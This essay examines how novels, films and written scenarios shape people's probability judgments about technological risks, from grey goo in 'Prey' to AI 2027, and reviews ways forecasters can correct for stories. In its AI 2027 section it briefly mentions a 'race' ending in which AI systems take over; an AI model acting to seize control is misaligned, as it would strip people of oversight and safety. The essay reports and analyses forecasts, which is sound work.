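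Cobb and Macoubrie also asked about *Prey*. Only 8% of respondents had read or talked about it, and they did not differ reliably from the others in how they weighed nanotechnology's risks against its benefits. The comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, because this group had only about 120 people. If half of the other respondents held some view, the share among those 120 would have had to differ by about 9 percentage points to be statistically significant. The question also grouped people who had read the novel with people who had only talked about it.

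The novel does not seem to have led many readers to look up the science either. Flagg describes a study of Amazon book purchases in which Joachim Schummer found no direct link between buying *Prey* and buying any non-fiction book. However, purchases are evidence of people's interests rather than their beliefs.

*Public Perception* argues that the doomsday scenarios of Drexler, Joy and Crichton mattered little, because Americans are not easily alarmed by Hollywood and people interested in science fiction also tend to be interested in science. The surveys are consistent with this. But people interested in science can still overestimate a danger, and the science fiction fans in the gene-editing survey expected both more benefits and more harms than other people.

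Awareness of nanotechnology stayed low for years after *Prey*. *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology* (Besley, 2010) cites annual American surveys in which 42% of people had heard nothing about it in 2006 and 37% had heard nothing in 2009. People who had an opinion generally expected more benefit than harm. So there is little sign that grey goo alarmed a public that knew almost nothing else about the field. However, some people may have picked up the idea from films without connecting it to the word "nanotechnology", which these surveys would not have detected.

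### How the same facts divided people

Many researchers expected people to view nanotechnology more favourably as they learned about it, because those who already knew about it liked it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this with 1,862 Americans. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on benefits, such as better treatments for disease, and one on risks. The risks paragraph covered harm from breathing in particles, damage to the environment and invisible spying devices, but not grey goo.

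Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater, and by how much. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4, with higher scores for a more favourable view. They also used long questionnaires to sort people by their values. "Individualists" prefer markets and private choice, while "communitarians" put more weight on the needs of the group. "Hierarchs" are comfortable with established authority, and "egalitarians" object to inequality.

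| Group | Average with the definition only | Average with the paragraphs on benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information barely changed the overall average, but it made people with different values disagree more. Kahan and colleagues explain that people find it easier to believe that something they admire is safe. Someone who already blames industry for inequality is more willing to believe that its new particles are harmful.

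The researchers call their results strong confirmation, which seems overstated because the changes were small on a scale from 1 to 4 and the statistical tests were lenient, particularly for the gap between hierarchs and egalitarians. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, also reports strong evidence that values shape people's attitudes.

The experiment gave stronger reason to doubt that learning about nanotechnology makes people favour it. Among participants who had read only the definition, 81% of those familiar with nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the others. But the familiar group also worried less about guns, mad cow disease and pornography, which learning about nanotechnology can hardly explain. Kahan told Pew Charitable Trusts that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new technologies first,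 so earlier polls had confused "cause with effect".

If two neutral paragraphs can move people in opposite directions, a novel might too. *Prey* could have made some readers more worried and others more dismissive, and an average would not show the split. Cobb and Macoubrie's result doesn't rule out such a split. Kahan and colleagues didn't test for one either, and they asked about the balance of risks and benefits, not how probable any harm was.

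### What specialists estimated in 2008

Numerical probabilities are available from people who already knew the scenario well. In July 2008, the organisers of a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the median answers, some of which appear here:

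| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |

The participants thought extinction from an accident, such as grey goo escaping from a laboratory, was one-tenth as likely as extinction from weapons. If they had relied only on the most famous story, they would probably have rated the accident as more likely. But a familiar story could still have raised both estimates by making people take self-copying machines seriously.

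Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, and they do not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the true medians could be lower. They also warn that the availability heuristic probably affected the results. The participants had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, and its programme included a talk on molecular manufacturing by Phoenix and a colleague.

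The figures are also hard to reconcile. The median for extinction from nanotechnology weapons (5%) is higher than the median for extinction from all wars (4%), although a weapon that killed everyone would most likely do so in a war. Terrorists could also use such weapons, and different people may have skipped different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But it does suggest that 5% was a rough impression of a frightening technology rather than a calculation.

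### Grey goo and the particles people breathe

Drexler (2004) complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, a Times Higher Education article, that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology and diverted attention from serious issues. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he still thought advanced nanotechnologies raised serious concerns.

Newspapers struggled to report both points. Drexler quotes a *Sydney Morning Herald* article that reported him as saying there was "nothing to fear from nanotechnology" and, two sentences later, that powerful weapons that did not copy themselves were a far more serious danger. A reader who stopped after the first statement would have taken the case against one scenario as reassurance about the whole field.

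Other people in the field objected to any talk of danger, whether or not it came from fiction. Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, said that some promoters and researchers had criticised it for mentioning harmful uses. She welcomed Cobb and Macoubrie's survey as proof that the public had heard the institute's message that deliberate misuse was a bigger problem than accidents. That is hard to believe, because most people had not heard of nanotechnology and the respondents were choosing from a list they had just heard.

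Exposure to nanoparticles was a more immediate danger, though a much less dramatic one. In July 2004, the Royal Society called for urgent research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit people's exposure. A particle can do harm without copying itself or escaping from anything, because a worker can breathe it in. Evidence about whether assemblers are possible therefore has no bearing on this risk.

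Grey goo may have drawn attention away from toxic particles, but there is little evidence that it did. When Drexler listed the issues it had drawn attention away from, he named research paths and strategic competition, not toxicity. In Cobb and Macoubrie's survey, more people chose particles in the body than self-copying robots as the risk to avoid. Health risks were also among the main concerns of Americans in focus groups the following year.

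Besley reports that critics thought funders were spending too little on nanotechnology's possible harms, and that news stories rarely mentioned risks to health or the environment. But there were few stories about nanotechnology, and most covered technical progress. Enthusiasm for the technology could therefore explain the neglect just as well as attention to grey goo could. To show that grey goo was responsible, a researcher would need to find that attention to toxicity fell when attention to grey goo rose. In the experiments with headlines about AI, reading about catastrophe had no consistent effect on how likely people thought present harms were.

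Besley cites surveys in which nanotechnology researchers expected many benefits but also worried about the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, perhaps more than the public did. With nuclear power, by contrast, experts rated the risk much lower than the public did.

### What the absence of a disaster shows

As of December 2026, nobody is known to have built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can feed and copy itself in the wild. The breakthrough to assemblers that Joy forecast did not arrive within his 20 years. Simpler nanotechnology is common. By mid-2010, one American project had listed more than 1,000 consumer products, such as sunscreens and stain-resistant clothing, whose makers said they used it.

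No laboratory has ever had a free-living replicator to lose control of, so there is no safety record from which to judge how dangerous one would be, or whether the people who worried about grey goo were wrong. The safety record for recombinant DNA, by contrast, was informative because thousands of laboratories did the experiments that people had feared.

The 2008 estimates also run to 2100. Someone who gave extinction from nanotechnology weapons a 5% probability, spread evenly over the 92 years, would have put the chance of it happening by 2026 at only about 1%. A sceptic would have put it at zero, so survival so far hardly favours either view.

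The lack of assemblers is better evidence, but how much it should change a person's estimate depends on when they expected assemblers to arrive. Suppose two people in 2000 both thought there was an 80% chance of assemblers by 2100 and a 10% chance that assemblers would cause extinction if they arrived, which put the risk at 8%. One was as optimistic about the technology as Joy and thought there was a 70% chance that assemblers would arrive before 2026, while the other thought there was only a 10% chance.

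With no assemblers by the end of 2026, the first person should give them about a 33% chance of arriving by 2100 (10 of the remaining 30 points), which lowers the risk of extinction to about 3.3%. The second should still give them about a 78% chance (70 of the remaining 90 points), which leaves the risk at about 7.8%. The absence of assemblers is strong evidence against Joy's timetable, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if someone eventually built them.

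## How forecasters can correct for stories

Governments and companies often ask professional forecasters for scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the future might unfold. Most research on how stories affect forecasters concerns these scenarios, not novels or films.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years scoring experts' political predictions, describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) an exercise in which specialists gave probabilities to possible futures for Canada, such as Quebec leaving or staying, and worked through detailed accounts of how each might come about. The futures covered every possibility and no two could both happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 1. After the exercise they added up to more than 1, because the specialists found something plausible in each story and raised its probability without lowering the others. Experts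 who liked to consider many points of view were normally better forecasters than those who explained everything with one big idea, but they were more prone to this error.

Scenarios can also make forecasts less accurate. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, showed 68 business students graphs of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's. About two-thirds of the students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, mentioning things like good reviews or a dispute with a supplier. The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Students without scenarios missed it by an average of 16.9 units, students with scenarios by about 24, and a commercial forecasting program by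 10.7.

Each pair of scenarios pointed in opposite directions, but students seem to have believed the one that matched the latest figure and ignored the other. In the researchers' statistical model of the steadier products, a final week 10 units above average raised forecasts by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them. Students were equally overconfident with and without the scenarios, yet they rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

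The experiment was a harsh test because demand was random, so no scenario could have contained useful information about it. In a real company, a manager who knew about a dispute with a supplier might write a useful scenario. The students were also forecasting sales, not the probability of a disaster. Still, a forecaster who has read both a utopian and a dystopian novel about a technology can't assume that they balance each other, because the dystopia may seem the obvious guide after a week of alarming news.

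### *AI 2027* and its record

The best argument for writing detailed scenarios anyway is that people can check them later. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought claims about the future were often too vague, so in *AI 2027* they wrote a concrete story, with numbers, in which an invented company called OpenBrain leads AI's progress to superintelligence. They acknowledged that it showed "one of many possible futures". They wrote it one period at a time, so each part had to follow from the last, then discarded the draft and started again. The published version has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race ahead.

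Members of the team now use the story as a measuring stick. They check whether events are following it or going somewhere else, estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story, and adjust their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the numerical predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70–90%. Some of the individual results were:

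| *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much by October |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0–2 months |
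| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | There was no sign of this |

This is a respectable record, and few forecasts are specific enough to grade. But the graders wrote the scenario, and the "pace" depends on how they average. They got 65% by averaging over categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they thought this gave computing power too much weight. An outside project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, lists evidence for and against each prediction, so readers can check the grading.

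Several of the story's misses were about how people and institutions would react. In the story, AI mattered more to the public than a survey showed it did, and leading companies had better security than they did in reality. The science fiction writers whose predictions Arb Research scored were also worse at judging technology's effects on society than its capabilities.

The predictions graded so far also cover the part of the story that was easier to predict. Correct predictions about revenue in 2025 are weak evidence about whether AI systems will take over, as they do in the "race" ending. Someone who grades a scenario mainly by its speed can assume that its plot is right and only its dates are wrong. The team guards against this by asking whether events have gone in another direction, but answering that question requires judgment.

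Readers can misunderstand even a carefully written scenario. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median estimates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2027 a combined 70%. The forecaster can set a story in 2027 while thinking the event will probably come later. A reader who remembers only the title may give 2027 far more than 15%.

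The team's forecasts moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents were improving faster than expected. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasters who follow the evidence should change their minds like this. The measurements the team cites explain the return to the story's original date better than the story's influence on its writers does, though that influence remains possible.

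*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but most forecasters underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These forecasts were about what AI could do, not how likely it was to cause harm.

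### Fictional scenarios in defence planning

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, warns governments about relying on fictional scenarios. American officials had turned to such scenarios partly because the 9/11 Commission blamed a "failure of imagination". Agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but they considered the plot highly unlikely and in effect treated its probability as zero.

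Writing scenarios can prevent that mistake but cause others. Planners may anchor on one scenario, judge it more likely because it is vivid and detailed, or become so frightened that they ignore how improbable it is. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

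They also say that President Bill Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. As with Reagan and *The Day After*, this is evidence about fiction's effect on policy, not on probability judgments.

Scenarios are more reliable for finding out how planners would respond to a crisis than for estimating how likely it is. In 2001, an exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal officials would clash. Those lessons were useful whether the chance of a smallpox attack was 1% or 0.01%.

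Montgomery and Nelson recommend commissioning varied scenarios, including dull ones, and involving experts. They also want planners to say which ideas come from fiction. These suggestions are sensible, but they rest on general research about judgment rather than on an experiment in which planners gave probabilities before and after reading a scenario.

One of their rules, a "minimal rewrite of the future", could itself cause deflation because it would exclude scenarios that depend on machine learning methods that do not yet exist. A planner who followed it in 2020 would have ruled out much of what AI developers did in the next six years. The rule is better for keeping a scenario's lessons relevant than for judging what is likely.

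### Warnings and retractions

Psychologists have tested several ways to reduce the influence of stories and false claims. The easiest methods are warning people beforehand and telling them afterwards that a story was false, but these have the weakest evidence when the source is fiction. There is better evidence for having people consider other outcomes, and training is the only method researchers have tested against a long series of real events. None of these experiments seems to have started with a probability estimate that a film had made too high or too low.

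In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave students stories that contained false facts, then tested their general knowledge. Warning students about the errors did not make them rely on the stories less. In case students were too busy following the text to check it, Marsh and Fazio also tried stories written for 11-year-olds, but these didn't help either. Students relied on the stories less when they had to press a key every time they noticed an error. According to Dreyer (2013) on the blog OnFiction, they still later repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed.

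A forecaster could go through a written scenario line by line and mark every claim that needs checking, which few people would do while watching a film.

Warnings work better in some other settings. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) found that people relied less on retracted information if they had first read a detailed explanation of how it can continue to influence them. The psychologist Hartmut Blank and a colleague pooled 25 studies of eyewitnesses who received false information about an event, and found that warning the witnesses afterwards cut its effect by more than half. Witnesses may do better than readers because they can go back to their own memory of the event, which forecasters can't do for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

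Retracting a story is even less reliable. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, ran an experiment with 160 people, some of whom read a supposedly factual story and then learned it was inaccurate. Readers thought much less of the author if the errors were deliberate, and they tried to correct for what they had read, but they kept the beliefs the story had given them. In Appel and Malečkar's experiment, by contrast, a murder story had only about half as much effect on readers who knew in advance that it was a fake.

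That comparison favours warning people before they read, but in 2018 Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy pooled 65 studies of misinformation in general and found that correcting people afterwards worked better. Corrections had a moderate average effect (r = .35), which was much weaker for false claims already circulating in the real world than for claims researchers had made up.

*Debunking*, a pooled analysis with 6,878 participants, found that corrections also work less well when people have thought of their own reasons for believing a false claim. This could make beliefs from films hard to correct, because a plot supplies reasons why each disaster follows from the last. *You don't have to tell a story!* found that plain corrections worked as well as corrections told as stories.

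Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a correction works. A correction can greatly reduce people's belief in a false claim and yet leave them more misled than if they had never heard it. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) defends a pooled analysis that combined measures of the reduction in belief and of the remaining effect, although only 28% of the experiments in the analysis reported both.

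Even a perfect correction would solve only part of a forecaster's problem. An engineer can explain that a nuclear power station cannot explode like an atom bomb, but the forecaster still has to estimate how likely other accidents are. A film like *The Terminator* also can't be retracted, because its makers never presented it as fact.

### Explaining a different outcome

If explaining an outcome makes people more confident in it, as in the experiments that Koehler reviewed, explaining a different outcome should reduce that confidence. In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested this with 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the probability that Montreal would finish first. Before estimating, some explained how Montreal might win, and some of those then explained how another team might win.

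| What the fans explained | Average probability that Montreal would win |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Montreal winning | 69% |
| Montreal winning, then St. Louis winning | 45% |
| Montreal winning, then Chicago winning | 51% |
| Montreal winning, then a team of their choice winning | 45% |
| Montreal winning, then Florida winning | 64% |

Explaining one plausible alternative was enough to remove nearly all of the increase. Using Florida as the alternative did not work, because it was a new team that almost everyone expected to come last. Trying to explain an implausible alternative may make the original outcome seem more likely.

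The alternative need not be the opposite of the original. In another of Hirt and Markman's experiments, students explained how a school football team might win narrowly and how it might win easily. This removed the bias as effectively as explaining a win for the other side, although the students still mainly remembered facts that favoured the team whose win they had explained. Producing a second explanation seems to have reminded them that the game could go many ways.

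These experiments are unusually relevant because they measured judged likelihood, which the baseball fans gave as a percentage. But explaining an alternative only brought the fans' estimate back to that of people who had explained nothing, which was probably too high. Those people gave Montreal a 46% chance but ranked Philadelphia slightly higher. If they also gave Philadelphia 46%, they had only 8% left for five other teams, four of which they thought had a reasonable chance.

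Someone who has just watched a film about an escaped virus could correct for its influence by explaining how the same laboratory might run safely for decades, or how a small leak might infect two workers and nobody else. Explaining how the virus might cure cancer would not help much.

Forecasters usually have to think of the alternatives themselves. In *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, Litchfield and Fan (2007) asked 204 students why employees kept stealing from a burger chain, without giving them a list of answers. Students who had to write two explanations wanted to ask more questions, on a wider range of subjects, than students who wrote one. They were also slightly less willing to act before learning more.

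But two good explanations can make people feel they already know enough. Students who produced both explanations at once wanted less information than students who produced one, imagined it was wrong, and then produced another. So it may be better to assume the first story is false before looking for a second. Litchfield and Fan measured people's desire for information, not the accuracy of their judgments.

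### Base rates and training

A forecaster can also start from how often similar things have happened. Goodwin and Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* cites a study in which more than 80% of entrepreneurs rated their business's chance of success at 70% or better, though only about 33% of new businesses survive. People tend to see their own case as unique and ignore similar ones, and a story encourages this by supplying names, places and motives.

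Forecasters can restate a film's event more broadly, which removes details that make it less probable and makes it possible to find a base rate. Goodwin and Wright point out that broadly defined events have more precedents, which makes their frequency easier to estimate. For example, nobody can look up how often a guard with gambling debts has let a virus out of a laboratory in Chicago, but there may be records of accidental releases from laboratories of any kind.

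Base rates are a better starting point than fictional plots because they are drawn from real events, but they have serious limits for new technologies. The record may be out of date or too short to include the worst events. Some events have no precedent at all, and Goodwin and Wright give the example of the Gulf Stream stopping within twenty years, which is close to the premise of *The Day After Tomorrow*. They conclude that every forecasting method has fundamental weaknesses for rare events, and suggest protecting against the harm these events could cause and appointing people to argue against the accepted view.

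The evidence for training comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive about an hour of training or none. The training taught them, among other things, to look for comparable cases, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Over four years, trained volunteers' accuracy scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers.

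The gain was modest, but the tournaments measured accuracy against real outcomes, which none of the experiments on warnings or explanations did. Most of the questions were about politics and economics and had answers within a year, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Someone estimating a danger decades away gets no such feedback. The tournaments also did not test whether training reduces the influence of fiction.

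### How a longer list can raise the estimate

Because a danger can arise by several routes, forecasters often list them. This helps them avoid the mistake the students and mechanics made, who overlooked missing causes when researchers left branches off a fault tree. But the list can also make the danger seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler's 1994 support theory explains why. People judge a description of an event rather than the event itself, and a more detailed description brings more supporting evidence to mind. "An accident from equipment failure, human error, fire or any other cause" can therefore seem more likely than "an accident", though the two mean the same thing.

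Small probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose a forecaster never gives any route less than 2%, because anything smaller feels like "never". If the routes exclude one another, 5 routes add up to at least 10%, and 25 add up to at least 50%. The forecaster could double the estimated danger by splitting "human error" and every other entry in two.

Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments found the opposite effect. People judged an outcome less likely when they learned the probability of each route to it. The results may differ because these people received the small probabilities from someone else and then formed an overall impression, whereas a forecaster who adds up their own estimates also adds up the errors in them.

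A higher total after listing the routes is sometimes correct, because the list may include a real danger that the forecaster had overlooked. To find out, the forecaster can also write down the chance that nothing happens and check that all the probabilities add up to 1. If the experts in Tetlock's exercise had done this, they would have had to lower some of their estimates.

### A worked forecast

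In this invented example, companies have started to build automated plants that grow engineered microbes. A client asks two forecasters, Ana and Ben, for the probability of a serious accident within 14 years. Both have seen a film in which a careless guard lets a microbe into a city's water supply and thousands die. Ana says 30% because she can easily imagine such an accident, and Ben says 1% because it sounds like a film.

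They begin by restating the event without the plot, leaving out the guard, the water supply and the thousands of deaths. The question becomes whether an accidental release from any of these plants will kill at least ten members of the public within 14 years. Deliberate attacks need a separate forecast because the evidence about them is different. Ana and Ben may already disagree less than they seemed to, since Ben had been judging one far-fetched sequence of events.

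Next, they look for a comparable rate. They find 20 industries that handle dangerous materials, each with 50 years of records, and count 5 accidents that killed at least ten members of the public. That is 5 in 1,000 industry-years, or 1 in 200 a year for each industry. The probability of at least one accident in 14 years is 1 − (1 − 1/200)¹⁴, or about 7%. Because this estimate is based on only five accidents, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%.

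They then ask how the new plants differ from the old industries. The operators have no experience with this equipment, and a microbe, unlike a spilled chemical, can multiply after it escapes. But the plants have better sensors. Ana and Ben write these reasons down and agree to double the rate to 1 in 100 a year, which gives about 13%. Doubling is a judgment, but a microbiologist or a safety engineer can examine it.

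They can also work backwards from their original answers:

| Yearly rate of accidents | Probability within 14 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,400 | 1% (Ben's first answer) |
| 1 in 200 | 7% (comparable industries) |
| 1 in 100 | 13% (after doubling) |
| 1 in 40 | 30% (Ana's first answer) |

To defend 30%, Ana would need reasons to think the plants are five times as dangerous as comparable industries. Ben would need reasons to think they are seven times as safe. Neither can find any that don't depend on the film.

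To check the answer, Ana divides the accident by its cause, counting only the first accident if there are several. Her first attempt adds up to 111%:

| Outcome within 14 years | Ana's first attempt | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Accident from equipment failure | 7% | 4% |
| Accident from a mistake by staff | 8% | 4% |
| Accident from fire, flood or power failure | 4% | 2% |
| Accident from any other cause | 5% | 3% |
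| No such accident | 87% | 87% |
| Total | 111% | 100% |

Her estimates for the four kinds of accident add up to 24%, but she has just put the chance of any accident at 13%. If the list reminded her of a danger that the comparable industries did not face, she should raise the 13%. She finds that it did not, so she scales the four estimates down proportionally to total 13%.

Last, forecasters ask whether they would have given the same answer if the film had never been made, or if it had shown the opposite, such as a plant whose careful staff stop an epidemic. Suppose Ana concludes that she would have left the rate at 1 in 200 without the film. If the film made her notice that microbes multiply, she can keep the adjustment, because that fact is true regardless of the film. If it only made the plants seem sinister, she should go back to 7%.

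People may not know how they would have answered if the film had never been made, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether they do. A colleague who has never heard of the film would be a better check. Ana and Ben could give this colleague the restated question and the industry records, and compare answers before discussing them.

Ben might still think the sensors outweigh the operators' inexperience, and stay at 7%. That would be a much more useful disagreement than one between 1% and 30%, because they could look up how well the sensors work.

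### Why a fixed adjustment fails

No simple rule, such as halving or doubling the probability of anything that has appeared in a film, could correct both Ana's and Ben's first answers, because the same film had pushed them in opposite directions. If 13% is the best estimate, halving would improve Ana's answer, from 30% to 15%, but make Ben's worse, from 1% to 0.5%. Doubling would raise Ben's only to 2%, and Ana's to 60%.

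A fixed rule would also make a careful forecast worse. Ana and Ben based their 13% on accident records and stated reasons, so they have no effect of the film to remove. If they halved the figure because the accident had appeared in a film, the film would then influence their forecast. People who have already discounted a danger because of Hollywood, as some of the students in Budapest seem to have done, would discount it twice.

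The film could still be weak evidence for or against the danger, depending on how its writers chose what to portray. A forecaster who applied one rule to all fiction would be treating a virologist's careful novel and a film about a planet-eating robot as equally informative.

Recent AI forecasts also give little support for discounting every prediction that sounds like science fiction. In Todd's comparison, doing so would have made most of the predictions less accurate. Only the company leaders' forecasts needed a discount, and it was small, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That adjustment came from comparing their past forecasts with what happened, which a forecaster can do for any source with a track record.
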